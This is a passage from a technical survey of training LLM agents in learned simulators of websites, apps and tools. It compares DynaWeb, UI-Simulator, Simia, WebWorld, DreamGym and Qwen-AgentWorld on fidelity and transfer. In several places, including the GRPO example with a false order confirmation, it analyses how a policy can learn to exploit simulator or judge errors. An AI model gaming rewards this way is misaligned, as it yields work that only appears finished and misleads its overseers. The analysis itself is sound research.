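If errors are independent, the chance that $T$ steps contain none is $(1 - 0.062)^T$, or about 72% for 5 steps, 38% for 15 and 14% for 30. The five-step chance rises to 86% if every step stays on the same page and falls to 53% if each opens a new one.

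These estimates are rough. The 12% includes only the worst predictions. Even if all of those scored zero, the rest would have averaged at most 3.9, so some of them had faults too. But many errors don't affect the task. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If errors cluster on a few difficult websites, more rollouts overall will be free of them, but almost none on those websites will be.

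Another problem is that Ding and colleagues scored individual transitions from recorded data, so each prediction started from a real page. During training, the simulator starts from a page it generated itself, and if that page contains an error, the next prediction may be less accurate than in the test. GameNGen's images decayed for this reason until its developers trained it on damaged frames. The calculation does fit Ding and colleagues' finding that their agents did best with imagined rollouts of four or five steps.

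The 97% for small changes is compatible with EnvSimBench's results because DynaWeb's simulator only has to describe what changes on the visible page, such as a menu opening, while EnvSimBench also requires hidden changes.

### Tests of video simulators

A video simulator can generate excellent frames and ignore the controls. Measures of image quality such as PSNR won't reveal this if the right action makes only a small difference to the picture. Bruce and colleagues therefore tested how much Genie's output depended on the action. They generated one continuation with the action codes inferred from the real video and another with random codes, then compared both with the real frames:

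$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}_t) - \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}'_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the real frame after $t$ steps, $\hat{x}_t$ is the frame generated with the inferred codes, and $\hat{x}'_t$ is the frame generated with random codes. A value near zero means the action hardly affected the generated frame. A high value shows that the codes influence the picture in a useful way, but not that each key press has the correct effect. If the game's key presses were recorded, a tester can check those effects more directly by training a classifier to recognise the key from real video and then applying it to the simulated video.

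Checking whether a place stays the same when the player returns to it requires a different test. The player turns away from a scene, waits and turns back, and the tester compares the scene before and after. Willison's experiment with Oasis was an informal version of this test, and the simulator failed as soon as he looked at the sky. The tester also has to check that the view turned, because a model that ignored the controls would show the same scene throughout and get a perfect score.

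In a stronger version of the test, the player changes something before leaving. If the player breaks a window, it should still be broken on return, so a model that restores the original scene from stored frames will fail. On a simulated desktop, the tester could type a sentence into a document, open another window over it, close that window and check that the sentence is still there.

The figures for how long Genie 3 and Genie 4 keep a scene consistent are hard to relate to such tests. "Two minutes" might mean that the general layout stays consistent for two minutes, or that every object does. An agent learning to find a key it saw earlier would need every object to stay consistent.

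### Errors that recorded actions don't reach

All the text benchmarks described here score predictions for actions that an agent or crawler has already taken. In AgentWorldBench's text environments, the agents were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and capable agents rarely take strange actions. A policy in training, by contrast, makes clumsy mistakes at first and may end up repeating whatever action the simulator wrongly rewards.

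Suppose a simulator makes a serious mistake on one recorded action in a thousand. A random test of 2,170 steps would contain about two such actions on average, with an 11% chance of containing none. Even if the judge gave each mistake a zero, the average score would drop by only about a tenth of a point. A policy trained in the simulator could still learn to trigger the mistake in every rollout.

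Data cleaning can also hide certain errors. Xiao and colleagues filtered WebWorld's training data to remove steps that changed nothing. WebWorld-Bench comes from the same pipeline, so it probably contains few clicks on buttons that do nothing, and is unlikely to reveal cases where WebWorld wrongly predicts a response to them.

A better test would be to run the trained policy's actions in a resettable copy of the real environment. The tester could then compare the simulated pages with the real ones at each step, and the success rate in simulation with the real one. This requires some interaction with the real environment, which the simulator was meant to avoid, but far less than training there would. The tester would have to repeat the test as the policy changes.

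### Do higher scores mean better training?

To show that a fidelity score predicts transfer, researchers would have to train agents the same way in many simulators with different scores, then compare the agents in the real environment. The available comparisons each involve only two simulators.

The most direct evidence on whether prediction scores matter for training comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The Qwen Team trained the same agent once with Qwen-AgentWorld-397B as the simulator, a specialised model that scored 58.71 on AgentWorldBench, and once with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that scored 50.81. The agent's results on two test suites rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points with the specialised simulator, and changed by +1.3 and −0.1 points with the general one. This is what one would expect if the AgentWorldBench score measures something useful, but the two models differ in many other ways, and two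 simulators are too few to establish a trend.

Ding and colleagues likewise found that agents did better after training with their fine-tuned simulator than with the same base model without fine-tuning. They published no fidelity score for the version without fine-tuning, so readers can't tell from this result how much a given gain in accuracy improves transfer.

Xiao and colleagues' lookahead experiment gives a weaker hint. An agent consulted a simulator before each action on MiniWob++, a collection of small web tasks. Its success rate was 64.8% with WebWorld as the simulator, 63.8% with GPT-4o and 64.3% with no simulator. The WebWorld models had scored about ten points higher than GPT-4o on factuality, but the agent's success rate was only one point higher with WebWorld, and the standard error of that rate was about two points.

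## Training experiments: supervised learning on simulated trajectories

One way to train an agent with a simulator is to have one model act in it and another model copy what the first one did. A capable model, the teacher, carries out tasks in the simulator. Filters discard the poor rollouts, and fine-tuning adjusts a smaller model, the student, to imitate the rest. Researchers then test the student in the real environment. Fine-tuning minimises

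$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, \hat{o}_{\le t}, a_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of rollouts that passed the filters, $q$ is the task, $a_t$ is what the teacher wrote at step $t$ and $\hat{o}_{\le t}$ are the observations predicted so far.

The predicted pages are only inputs, so the student never learns to reproduce them. A wrong price does little harm if the teacher's next action makes sense for the page it was given. A false order confirmation does more harm, because the teacher stops there and the demonstration lacks the address and payment steps. Supervised learning is still a milder test of a simulator than reinforcement learning, because the teacher's weights stay fixed. The teacher may encounter the simulator's errors, but it doesn't learn to seek them out.

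### Four ways to produce demonstrations

In UI-Simulator, Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as both the teacher and the simulator. The teacher generates small goals to guide its exploration, such as checking the order history. A model then labels the finished rollout with an instruction, and the teacher rewrites its reasoning to fit the instruction. Filters remove rollouts in which an action targets an invalid element, has no meaningful effect, or differs from the action named in the reasoning.

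A variant called UI-Simulator-Grow selects new training tasks using the student's loss on the teacher's actions. It measures this loss on a set of validation tasks, drops the quarters with the lowest and highest loss, and generates variations on the rest. For example, "search running shoes" might become "search slippers". Each new round also includes some representative old tasks so that the student doesn't forget them. Loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it can be high on a task the student would have completed another way.

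Simia has no separate teacher, because GPT-5 or o4-mini writes each whole trajectory in one call. The student learns only from the agent's part.

WebSynthesis, which Gao, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses Monte Carlo tree search inside a simulator. In its standard form, this search repeats four steps:

1. Start at the first page and follow the branch that looks most promising, with some preference for branches it has rarely tried.
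2. Try a new action at the end of that branch, and have the simulator predict the result.
3. Score the result.
4. Pass the score back to every earlier step on the branch.

A high-scoring branch can then become a demonstration. The search may find a better route than a single attempt would, but it also favors branches where a simulated page falsely shows success. Search is therefore more likely than filtering finished rollouts to select trajectories that succeed only because of simulator errors.

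According to Xiao and colleagues, the simulator in WebSynthesis has 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 4,000 trajectories and is shown only the latest page. They re-created it by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the published data. On their prediction benchmark, fine-tuning raised the model's factuality score for work across several tabs from 34.0 to 73.2, but lowered its score for long interactions from 41.4 to 24.2. Deep branches require consistency over long interactions. Gao and colleagues evaluated WebSynthesis by the finished agent's success rate, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the quality of the agent's other components as well as the simulator's.

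For WebWorld, Xiao and colleagues start from a concrete task, such as booking a flight to London on 15 March, and have a language model make it vague. An agent explores the simulator with the vague goal, and a model turns the result into a new concrete task. The agent then attempts that task, and only successful attempts enter the training set.

Keeping only successful trajectories is risky with WebWorld because the simulator tends to predict outcomes that favor the agent. Suppose 30% of attempts would work on the real site, and the simulator shows a false success for 10% of the rest. A filter that accepts every apparent success would keep 37 of every 100 attempts, and 7 of those 37 (19%) would demonstrate a procedure that fails on the real site.

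### Results in the real environments

The students improved on all the main test suites:

| System | Student | Simulated trajectories | Test | Before | After | After training on real trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Simulator | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2,000 | WebArena | 2.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 (similar number) |
| UI-Simulator | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,300 | AndroidWorld | 0.0 | 8.6 | 4.7 (similar number) |
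| Simia | Qwen3-8B | 90,000 | τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 49.3 | 35.7 (about 5,000) |
| Simia | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30,000 | OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 | 25.9 (76) |
| Simia | Qwen3-8B | 15,000 | AgentBench, three parts | 32.8 | 42.6 | 40.6 (668) |
| WebWorld | Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | MiniWob++ | 49.4 | 59.3 | No such test |
| WebWorld | Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | WebArena | 9.8 | 20.7 | No such test |

The UI-Simulator rows are for the version without retrieval. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves airline and retail customers played by GPT-4.1. OfficeBench tasks span several office applications, and the three parts of AgentBench cover an operating system, online shopping and web browsing.

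UI-Simulator's percentages correspond to small numbers of completed tasks. Of WebArena's 812 tasks, the student model completed 19 before training and 51 after. OS-Genesis, which collected its trajectories on WebArena's own sites and used the stronger GPT-4o as teacher, reached 50. UI-Simulator-Grow reached 58, one more than the untrained Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. It used 66% as many trajectories as the standard retrieval version, which reached 52.

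WebWorld's gains are larger, at 9.9 points on MiniWob++ and 10.9 on WebArena, both well beyond the reported standard errors. Qwen3-14B also improved, by 8.3 and 9.2 points. But the two projects' WebArena scores are not comparable, because GPT-4o scored 13.1% in Wang and colleagues' results and 26.6% in Xiao and colleagues'.

The gains from WebWorld also varied widely between sites. Qwen3-8B rose from 5.0% to 23.3% on WebArena's forum and from 9.4% to 21.4% on the code-hosting site. It gained only 3.6 points on the shopping sites and lost 0.7 on the remaining tasks. Learning to write valid commands would probably have helped on every site, so Qwen3-8B seems to have learned something more specific. It is unclear whether it learned this from WebWorld's pages or from the agent that acted on them.

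### How much comes from the teacher

A student can improve for reasons unrelated to the simulator. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 2.0% on OfficeBench before fine-tuning, because its reasoning became extremely long and repetitive. After fine-tuning on 76 real trajectories from o4-mini, it scored 29.6%. So few demonstrations can't teach much about office software, so most of this gain probably came from learning to act in the expected way. Fine-tuning on the 30,000 simulated trajectories brought the score to 44.0%.

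An experiment could separate the simulator's contribution from the teacher's by having the same teacher produce the same number of trajectories, for the same kinds of task, in both the simulator and the real environment. Simia's main experiments used far more simulated trajectories than real ones, so Li and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size. Students trained on simulated data did about as well as students trained on real data on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better on τ²-Bench.

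OfficeBench is the best-controlled of these comparisons because o4-mini generated the real trajectories and was one of the two models that generated the simulated ones. Equal amounts of real and simulated data gave similar results there, so the main benefit of simulation may be that it can turn 76 trajectories into 30,000. On AgentBench, training Qwen3-8B on the full simulated set beat training it on the 668 real trajectories by only 2.0 points, and on the shopping part the model trained on real data scored slightly higher.

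Li and colleagues also compared trajectories written by GPT-5 and o4-mini by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 15,000 from each. On the airline tasks, Qwen scored 30% with GPT-5's trajectories and 20% with o4-mini's, although GPT-5 and o4-mini themselves scored 58% and 57%. Skill at the task therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the datasets. GPT-5 may have written more useful simulated customers or tool replies, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the agent's actions because one call produces them all. On OfficeBench, Qwen scored about one point higher with o4-mini's trajectories.

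UI-Simulator comes closer to the ideal experiment. Wang and colleagues used the same method to collect a similar number of trajectories on the real WebArena sites. The student completed 19 tasks before any training, 35 after training on the real-site trajectories and 51 after training on the simulated ones. Training without a simulator therefore produced about half of the total gain. The simulator's 16-task advantage is only about 1.8 times its standard error, if the two results are independent.

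Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to limits of the real sites. A search may find nothing, some account pages need a login, and a handful of test accounts gives nearly identical settings pages. The simulator can invent products, accounts and settings whenever the teacher needs them. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from the simulator being more permissive than the real site, and so less faithful to it. The student also gets less practice with the failed searches it will meet on real sites.

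For WebWorld, Xiao and colleagues don't report training an agent on real trajectories for comparison, and they don't name the model that acted in the simulator. Trajectories from a strong model acting on WebArena's own sites might have improved the agent as much or more. The experiment shows that trajectories from WebWorld can improve an agent, but not how much of the improvement depends on what WebWorld learned about websites.

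### More realistic pages and better students

UI-Simulator's version with retrieval offers a small test of whether fidelity improves transfer. It uses the same teacher and student as the version without retrieval, but its simulator can consult recorded pages from the test environment. Three annotators with computer science degrees rated samples of the trajectories from both:

| Environment | Trajectories with reasonable pages, without retrieval | With retrieval | Student's success, without retrieval | With retrieval |
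|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 87.5% | 95.2% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| AndroidWorld | 88.8% | 87.3% | 8.6% | 12.9% |

On the web, annotators rated the simulated pages more reasonable with retrieval, but the student completed only one more task. On Android, retrieval slightly lowered the ratings, but the student did clearly better. Human plausibility ratings are therefore a poor guide to transfer here. Retrieved Android screens may have taught the student what the test apps contain, which these ratings wouldn't measure.

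The variety of the trajectories had a clearer effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the small goals that guide the teacher, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements, and the student completed only 14 WebArena tasks, five fewer than before training. When they had the simulator write each page in a single step, which made the pages more alike, the student completed 33 tasks instead of 52.

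Training on varied pages may also keep a student from memorising one site's layout. Wang and colleagues shuffled WebArena's layouts without changing the content or the solutions. The score of the student trained without retrieval fell from 6.3% to 5.5%, while that of the OS-Genesis student, trained on the real sites, fell from 6.2% to 4.4%. The differences amount to a few tasks, but the OS-Genesis student's larger drop is what one would expect if training on the real sites had taught it some of their layout.

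### Training the agent itself to predict

An agent should benefit from learning how its environment responds, even without a teacher, if that knowledge is useful in itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, tested this with a method called SPA. The agent plays in the real environment rather than a learned simulator, and its policy learns to predict what its own actions will do.

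Before acting, the agent describes the current state, may write a plan, and predicts the state that its actions will produce. A program then replaces the description and the prediction with the true states, leaving the plan and actions unchanged. The agent is fine-tuned on the corrected text and then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, using PPO.

The main tests were Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice with holes, and a small version of Sudoku. The group also added a plain description of important positions to the boards of symbols, for instance the coordinates of the player and the boxes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the success rates were:

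| Game | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | With state descriptions | With state descriptions and prediction training (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3% | 25.6% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| FrozenLake | 17.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 70.9% |
| Sudoku | 1.6% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, the better descriptions account for 27 of the 34 points gained over plain reinforcement learning, and prediction training accounts for the other 7. In FrozenLake, prediction training accounts for 43 of the 49 points gained. All figures come from single runs.

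Chen and colleagues ran several controls on Sokoban to check that the gain came from prediction. When they hid the states during fine-tuning, so that the agent learned only from its plans and actions, fine-tuning did not improve the later reinforcement learning. When they trained the agent on its own guesses about the states instead of the true ones, success fell to 39.2%, compared with 52.7% without any prediction training. An agent therefore needs to learn accurate dynamics, and learning false ones can leave it worse off, as would also be the case if it learned to predict the output of a faulty simulator.

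The fine-tuning was useful mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning. Immediately after fine-tuning, the agent completed only 8.3% of Sokoban puzzles, down from 15.7% beforehand with the same state descriptions. It overtook the other agents only after reinforcement learning. Its skills were also specific to the game, since an agent trained on Sokoban scored 15.9% on FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model.

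SPA had access to the true state of each game. A web agent could use the next recorded page as its target, but the page doesn't show everything in the site's database. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, is somewhat closer to ordinary agent work. SPA raised a smaller model's success rate on it from 30.4% to 52.1%.

The Qwen Team applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, where the model trained to simulate environments can also become the agent. The team reports that training the model as a simulator first improved results on seven benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, BFCL v4, Claw-Eval, QwenClawBench and WideSearch. These include terminal work, software repair, tool calls and web research, so the benefit appears to extend well beyond grid games. But the team notes that predicting observations also exercises factual knowledge,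 reasoning and the handling of long inputs. Better scores alone therefore don't show that the agent has learned to foresee the consequences of its actions.

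## Training experiments: reinforcement learning inside a text simulator

In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions, so it can learn to keep returning to a page that the simulator got wrong.

### One training step with four rollouts

Suppose a policy makes four attempts to order a desk lamp in a simulated shop. Each attempt, or rollout, ends when the policy stops or reaches the step limit, and a judge then gives it a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO computes an advantage $\hat{A}_i$ for each rollout $i$, which is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the mean of the four rewards.

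| Rollout | What happens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the simulator were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent enters an address, pays and gets a confirmation | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | The agent clicks "Add to Cart", gets a false order confirmation and stops | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| C | The agent orders a floor lamp | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | The agent runs out of steps in the search results | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

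The update raises the probability of what the policy wrote in A and B and lowers the probability of what it wrote in C and D. It doesn't train the policy on the text of the pages, because the simulator wrote that. Because of one false page, B is rewarded as much as A instead of being penalized. If the policy later takes B's shortcut in all four rollouts, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so those rollouts give it no training signal to return to paying.

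Ding and colleagues trained DynaWeb's agent with a variant of GRPO called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). It compares the new policy with the one that produced the rollouts by a single ratio per rollout,

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $y_i$ is everything the policy wrote in rollout $i$ and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. If the new policy makes every token 1% more probable, $s_i$ is 1.01 at any length. Without the exponent, the ratio for 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. Training then maximises the group's average of

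$$\min\left(s_i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right).$$

For a rollout with a positive advantage, this stops growing once $s_i$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, so a single group can't move the policy far. But the limit applies to each round of updates separately, so a shortcut that keeps earning rewards can still gradually come to dominate the policy's behavior.

Judges make mistakes too, and some do more damage than others. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) includes a bound for GRPO with predicted rewards. Under the paper's assumptions, after $K$ updates with step size $\eta$, the policy's expected shortfall from the best possible return is at most

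$$\left(1 - \frac{\eta\mu}{4}\right)^K \Delta_0 + \frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2 + \frac{4L\eta}{\mu}V.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall, $B$ is an upper bound on the systematic error in the rewards, $V$ is a variance that includes the judge's random errors, and $M$, $L$ and $\mu$ are constants of the problem. More updates shrink the first term, and smaller steps shrink the last. Neither affects the middle term, so a systematic error can leave a shortfall that further training does not remove. Bias does harm when it favours particular behaviour, as when a judge accepts every false confirmation. A judge that adds 0.1 to every score does no harm, because the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same.

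*WM-R1* (2026) describes a version of this procedure for agents that work from screenshots. Before choosing an action, the agent can use the simulator to preview the result. During training, the same simulator also generates the outcome of the chosen action, so previews probably match outcomes more often than they would on a real device. An agent could learn to rely on them too much.

### Mixing imagined and real trajectories

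DynaWeb's agent is a Llama-3.1-8B model that the NNetNav project had already fine-tuned on recorded web tasks. Ding and colleagues trained one version for WebArena and one for live sites, each with a simulator fitted to recordings from that setting. Imagined rollouts ran for up to five steps. During training, the researchers randomly replaced half of these rollouts with successful real trajectories from the agent's earlier fine-tuning data.

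These "expert" trajectories can change the training signal from a group. If they earn a reward of 1 and a group contains two of them and two failed imagined rollouts, the expert trajectories get an advantage of +1 and the failures get −1. In a group of four failures, every rollout would get an advantage of 0 and the agent would learn nothing. Expert trajectories therefore let the agent keep learning from tasks it can't yet do, but part of that learning is imitation.

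DynaWeb raised its agent's success rate on WebArena from 15.8% to 31.0%. WebRL, in which an agent explores real sites and then learns offline from its scored attempts, reached 26.7%, and an agent that used a simulator only for lookahead reached 22.4%. DynaWeb's lead over WebRL is about 1.9 times its standard error, if the results are independent and cover all 812 tasks. DynaWeb's gains over the starting agent ranged from 27 percentage points on the forum to 6 on the map site, where WebRL did slightly better than DynaWeb.

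In the main results, training raised the agent's success rate on WebVoyager's live sites from 28.9% to 38.7%. In a later comparison, Ding and colleagues report 35.4% for what appears to be the same agent and don't explain the difference. The lower figure would reduce the gain from 9.8 points to 6.5 and the lead over WebRL from 6.1 points to 2.8. On GitHub, success fell from 14.1% to 11.2% after training. Ding and colleagues suggest that sites like GitHub need longer plans with many possible branches.

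They also varied three parts of the design:

- Rollout length: agents did best with imagined rollouts of about four or five steps. Shorter ones often ended before the task was complete, and longer ones accumulated errors.
- Share of real data: agents that trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than the supervised starting agent. With about 40% real trajectories they did much better than it, and adding more brought diminishing returns.
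- Simulator training: with the same base model as the simulator but no fine-tuning, success was 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on WebVoyager. With the fine-tuned simulator it was 31.0% and 35.4%.

The second result shows that practice in a simulator can make an agent worse in the real environment. This result alone doesn't show that the agent exploited the simulator. If it had, its success in the simulator would have risen while its real success fell. An agent that had learned from confusing pages might do worse in both.

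In the third result, the agent that used an untrained simulator still improved on WebArena. It scored 20.9%, which is 5.1 points above the starting agent and a third of the full gain, though some of that improvement may come from the expert trajectories. On WebVoyager, the untrained simulator brought no gain.

### Simulated practice before real practice

Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym both on its own and as preparation for real training. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared three procedures: reinforcement learning in the real test environment with 80,000 recorded steps, learning only in the simulator, and learning in the simulator followed by 5,000 real steps. WebShop is a practice shop with more than a million products, and WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

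| Test | Algorithm | Real only (80,000 steps) | Simulated only | Simulated, then real (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GRPO | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| WebShop | PPO | 64.1% | 61.2% | 67.9% |
| ALFWorld | GRPO | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| ALFWorld | PPO | 67.0% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| WebArena-Lite | GRPO | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| WebArena-Lite | PPO | 6.3% | 11.8% | 12.7% |

On WebShop, agents that practised in DreamGym did nearly as well as agents that practised in the real environment, and both did far better than agents trained by supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 recorded steps, which averaged 33.3%. On ALFWorld, agents that practised only in DreamGym did no better than agents trained with the same kind of fine-tuning, which averaged 67.2%.

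WebArena-Lite is the one test where simulated practice clearly beat real practice, but the real practice there was weak. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers, which allowed at most four attempts at a time. Some attempts failed to execute, and WebArena's checker misjudged others. The advantage was about five percentage points, or only about nine tasks. The paper's headline gain of over 30% on WebArena is a relative increase over the low scores from real practice.

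Chen and colleagues list simulated-only training as using no real data, but they count only the data from the agent's own practice. The simulator was trained on 3,600 recorded trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At roughly ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, or roughly half to two-thirds of the 80,000 listed for real-only training. However, many of the recordings already existed, and collecting them did not require running an untrained agent on a site.

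Following simulated practice with a short period of real practice gave the best results overall, beating real-only training in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, test and algorithm. Simulated practice can give an agent enough skill to succeed sometimes in the real environment, where a beginner might fail every attempt in a group. Real practice can then correct habits that work only in the simulator.

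On WebArena, training in the simulator took between a third and a fifth as long as training in the real environment, including the time to collect rollouts. Skills also carried over between the two web tests. Agents trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than agents fine-tuned on WebArena recordings. The WebShop agents did much worse on ALFWorld's household tasks.

### More helpful errors and better-matched tasks

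A simulator can also be more useful for training because it differs from the real environment. Li and colleagues found a possible case with Simia. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated office trajectories, then trained it with GRPO for 64 steps on tasks that involve one application. OpenAI's o4-mini acted as both simulator and judge. In the real OfficeBench environment, the results on harder tasks were:

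| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's advantage to its more detailed error messages. When the agent tries to schedule a meeting that can't go ahead, OfficeBench returns a short, fixed failure message. The simulator's message might include the reason, such as an overlap with a lunch break, so the agent can correct the time and earn the reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, suggests that simulated responses may also be more consistent and easier to explore.

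The explanation is plausible, but the effect is small. The published percentages fit tests of 51 and 55 tasks, which would mean that training in the simulator beat training in the real environment by about five tasks out of 106. The difference is smaller than its standard error. Li and colleagues did not compare simulated with real training on τ²-Bench, where simulated reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.3% to 51.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.1% to 42.8%.

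Choosing tasks of the right difficulty is another way to get more from each rollout. If each rollout has a 10% chance of success, only 34% of groups of four rollouts contain both a success and a failure, compared with 88% if the chance is 50%. DreamGym's task generator targets such tasks, and removing it lowered success from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, made difficulty the simulator's training goal. Their simulator writes tasks with reference answers or checks but doesn't predict what happens after each action, so it is closer to an exam writer than to a learned shop. The agent trains with GRPO on the tasks. Meanwhile, the simulator learns from its own output, giving more weight to tasks with a high reward

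$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\right),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the agent's success rate on a batch and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. The agent's success on new tasks began at about 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60% as the tasks became more demanding.

Training with GenEnv raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over five tests from 33.0 to 53.6. Its ALFWorld score rose from 14.2 to 54.5, but Guo and colleagues scored single decisions there, so the figure isn't comparable with DreamGym's. Adaptive difficulty accounts for some of the improvement, as GenEnv did worse when the simulator wasn't trained. Training on a fixed set of 3.3 times as much synthetic data from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse, though only narrowly (0.438 against 0.458 in validation). The results provide little evidence on whether agents can learn from predicted pages,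 because GenEnv doesn't generate any.

### Injected faults and invented worlds

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the largest of these experiments. One of them uses tasks for OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work such as sorting email, scheduling and managing files. The Qwen Team turned a small pool of real recordings into 4,000 simulated environments by varying the initial state and the request. It then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in them for up to 50 turns per task:

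| Simulator | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The simulator's training included no OpenClaw data, so its knowledge of other software seems to have been enough to make the practice useful.

In a second experiment, agents trained to use tools in a simulator that was instructed to introduce faults. A service might fail intermittently, return only the first page of a long list, leave out an intermediate result, or complete only part of a batch of changes. The agent then had to retry, request the next page, or check what had been done.

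The Qwen Team tested the agents on two sets of real tool tasks, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, where code checks the result. Training in the simulator without these instructions changed the Tool Decathlon score from 32.4 to 31.5 and the MCPMark score from 21.5 to 24.6. With them, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. The MCPMark gain from 21.5 to 33.8 is equivalent to solving about 16 more of its 127 tasks. Scores rose from 25.0 to 42.9 on tasks in the note-taking app Notion but did not improve on GitHub tasks.

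The faults may not explain all of the improvement. The instructions also specified how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state would count as success. They came from real trajectories that had passed automatic checks, so they gave the simulator reliable information as well as making the tasks harder. The Qwen Team attributes the failure of uncontrolled training to a lack of such grounding. A developer could separate the two effects by giving the simulator the same information without the faults.

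For search, the team invented fictional worlds. In one, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. In another, a smartphone ranking from 2029 lists nonexistent models from real brands. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to pick up false beliefs about the real world than if a simulated search engine made up plausible facts about real companies. The survey describes a related method called SPICE, in which a language model writes questions from a document and then has to answer them without it.

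Because the simulated search results gave only partial information, the agent had to open pages, compare sources and search again. After the 35-billion-parameter agent trained in 1,000 invented worlds, its score on WideSearch, a set of 200 real web research tasks, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The score is F1 per table cell, which penalises both missing and wrong entries. A 397-billion-parameter agent improved less, from 70.1 to 74.0.

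The Qwen Team then compared training in the simulator with training on a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the simulator agent reached a score of 50.3 and the live-search agent reached 45.6. Both learned to search less often, but the simulator agent increased its page extractions from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, while the live-search agent cut them to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information.

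The comparison matched the starting model and the number of training steps, but not the tasks or the compute. A live search engine has no pages about the invented worlds, so the agent that trained on it must have had different questions. The simulated search results were also deliberately less informative. A training step takes more compute when the agent opens more pages, and a 397-billion-parameter model generated every simulated page. This set of artificial tasks prepared the agent for WideSearch better than the team's live training did, but a real search engine with equally demanding questions might have done as well. The habit of opening more pages is useful for filling in large tables, but it would waste time on questions that a search result already answers.

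### Is simulated experience enough?

Results differ most clearly on whether an agent can learn from simulated rollouts alone. DynaWeb's agents tended to get worse without real trajectories, while the agents in DreamGym, Simia and Qwen-AgentWorld improved without real interaction during reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is that the agents started at different skill levels, since training in a flawed simulator can improve a weak agent but make a stronger one worse. DynaWeb's agent had already learned from real demonstrations and completed 15.8% of WebArena's tasks. DreamGym's version of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 9.1% with GRPO and 10.9% with PPO on WebArena-Lite after simulated training. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it suggests that the groups mean different things by "enough".

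The simulators also receive different amounts of information. DynaWeb's gets only the current page, while DreamGym's and Simia's get the whole interaction and recorded examples. When Chen and colleagues removed DreamGym's retrieved examples, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 59.2%. Real data was therefore present in every rollout, although it reached the agent through the simulator rather than as demonstrations.

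The reward may matter as much. The Qwen Team's search tasks had answers fixed in advance, while DynaWeb's judge has only the predicted pages as evidence. Expert trajectories would partly make up for this, because they succeeded on real sites.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* identifies another cause, "hallucination drift". As the agent's behaviour changes, it reaches situations that the simulator's training didn't cover, and the simulator's responses become less like those of any real environment. The risk should grow with the length of training, and most of these runs were short. Simia's lasted 64 steps, and the Qwen Team's comparison with live search covered 60.

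### Does the simulator need special training?

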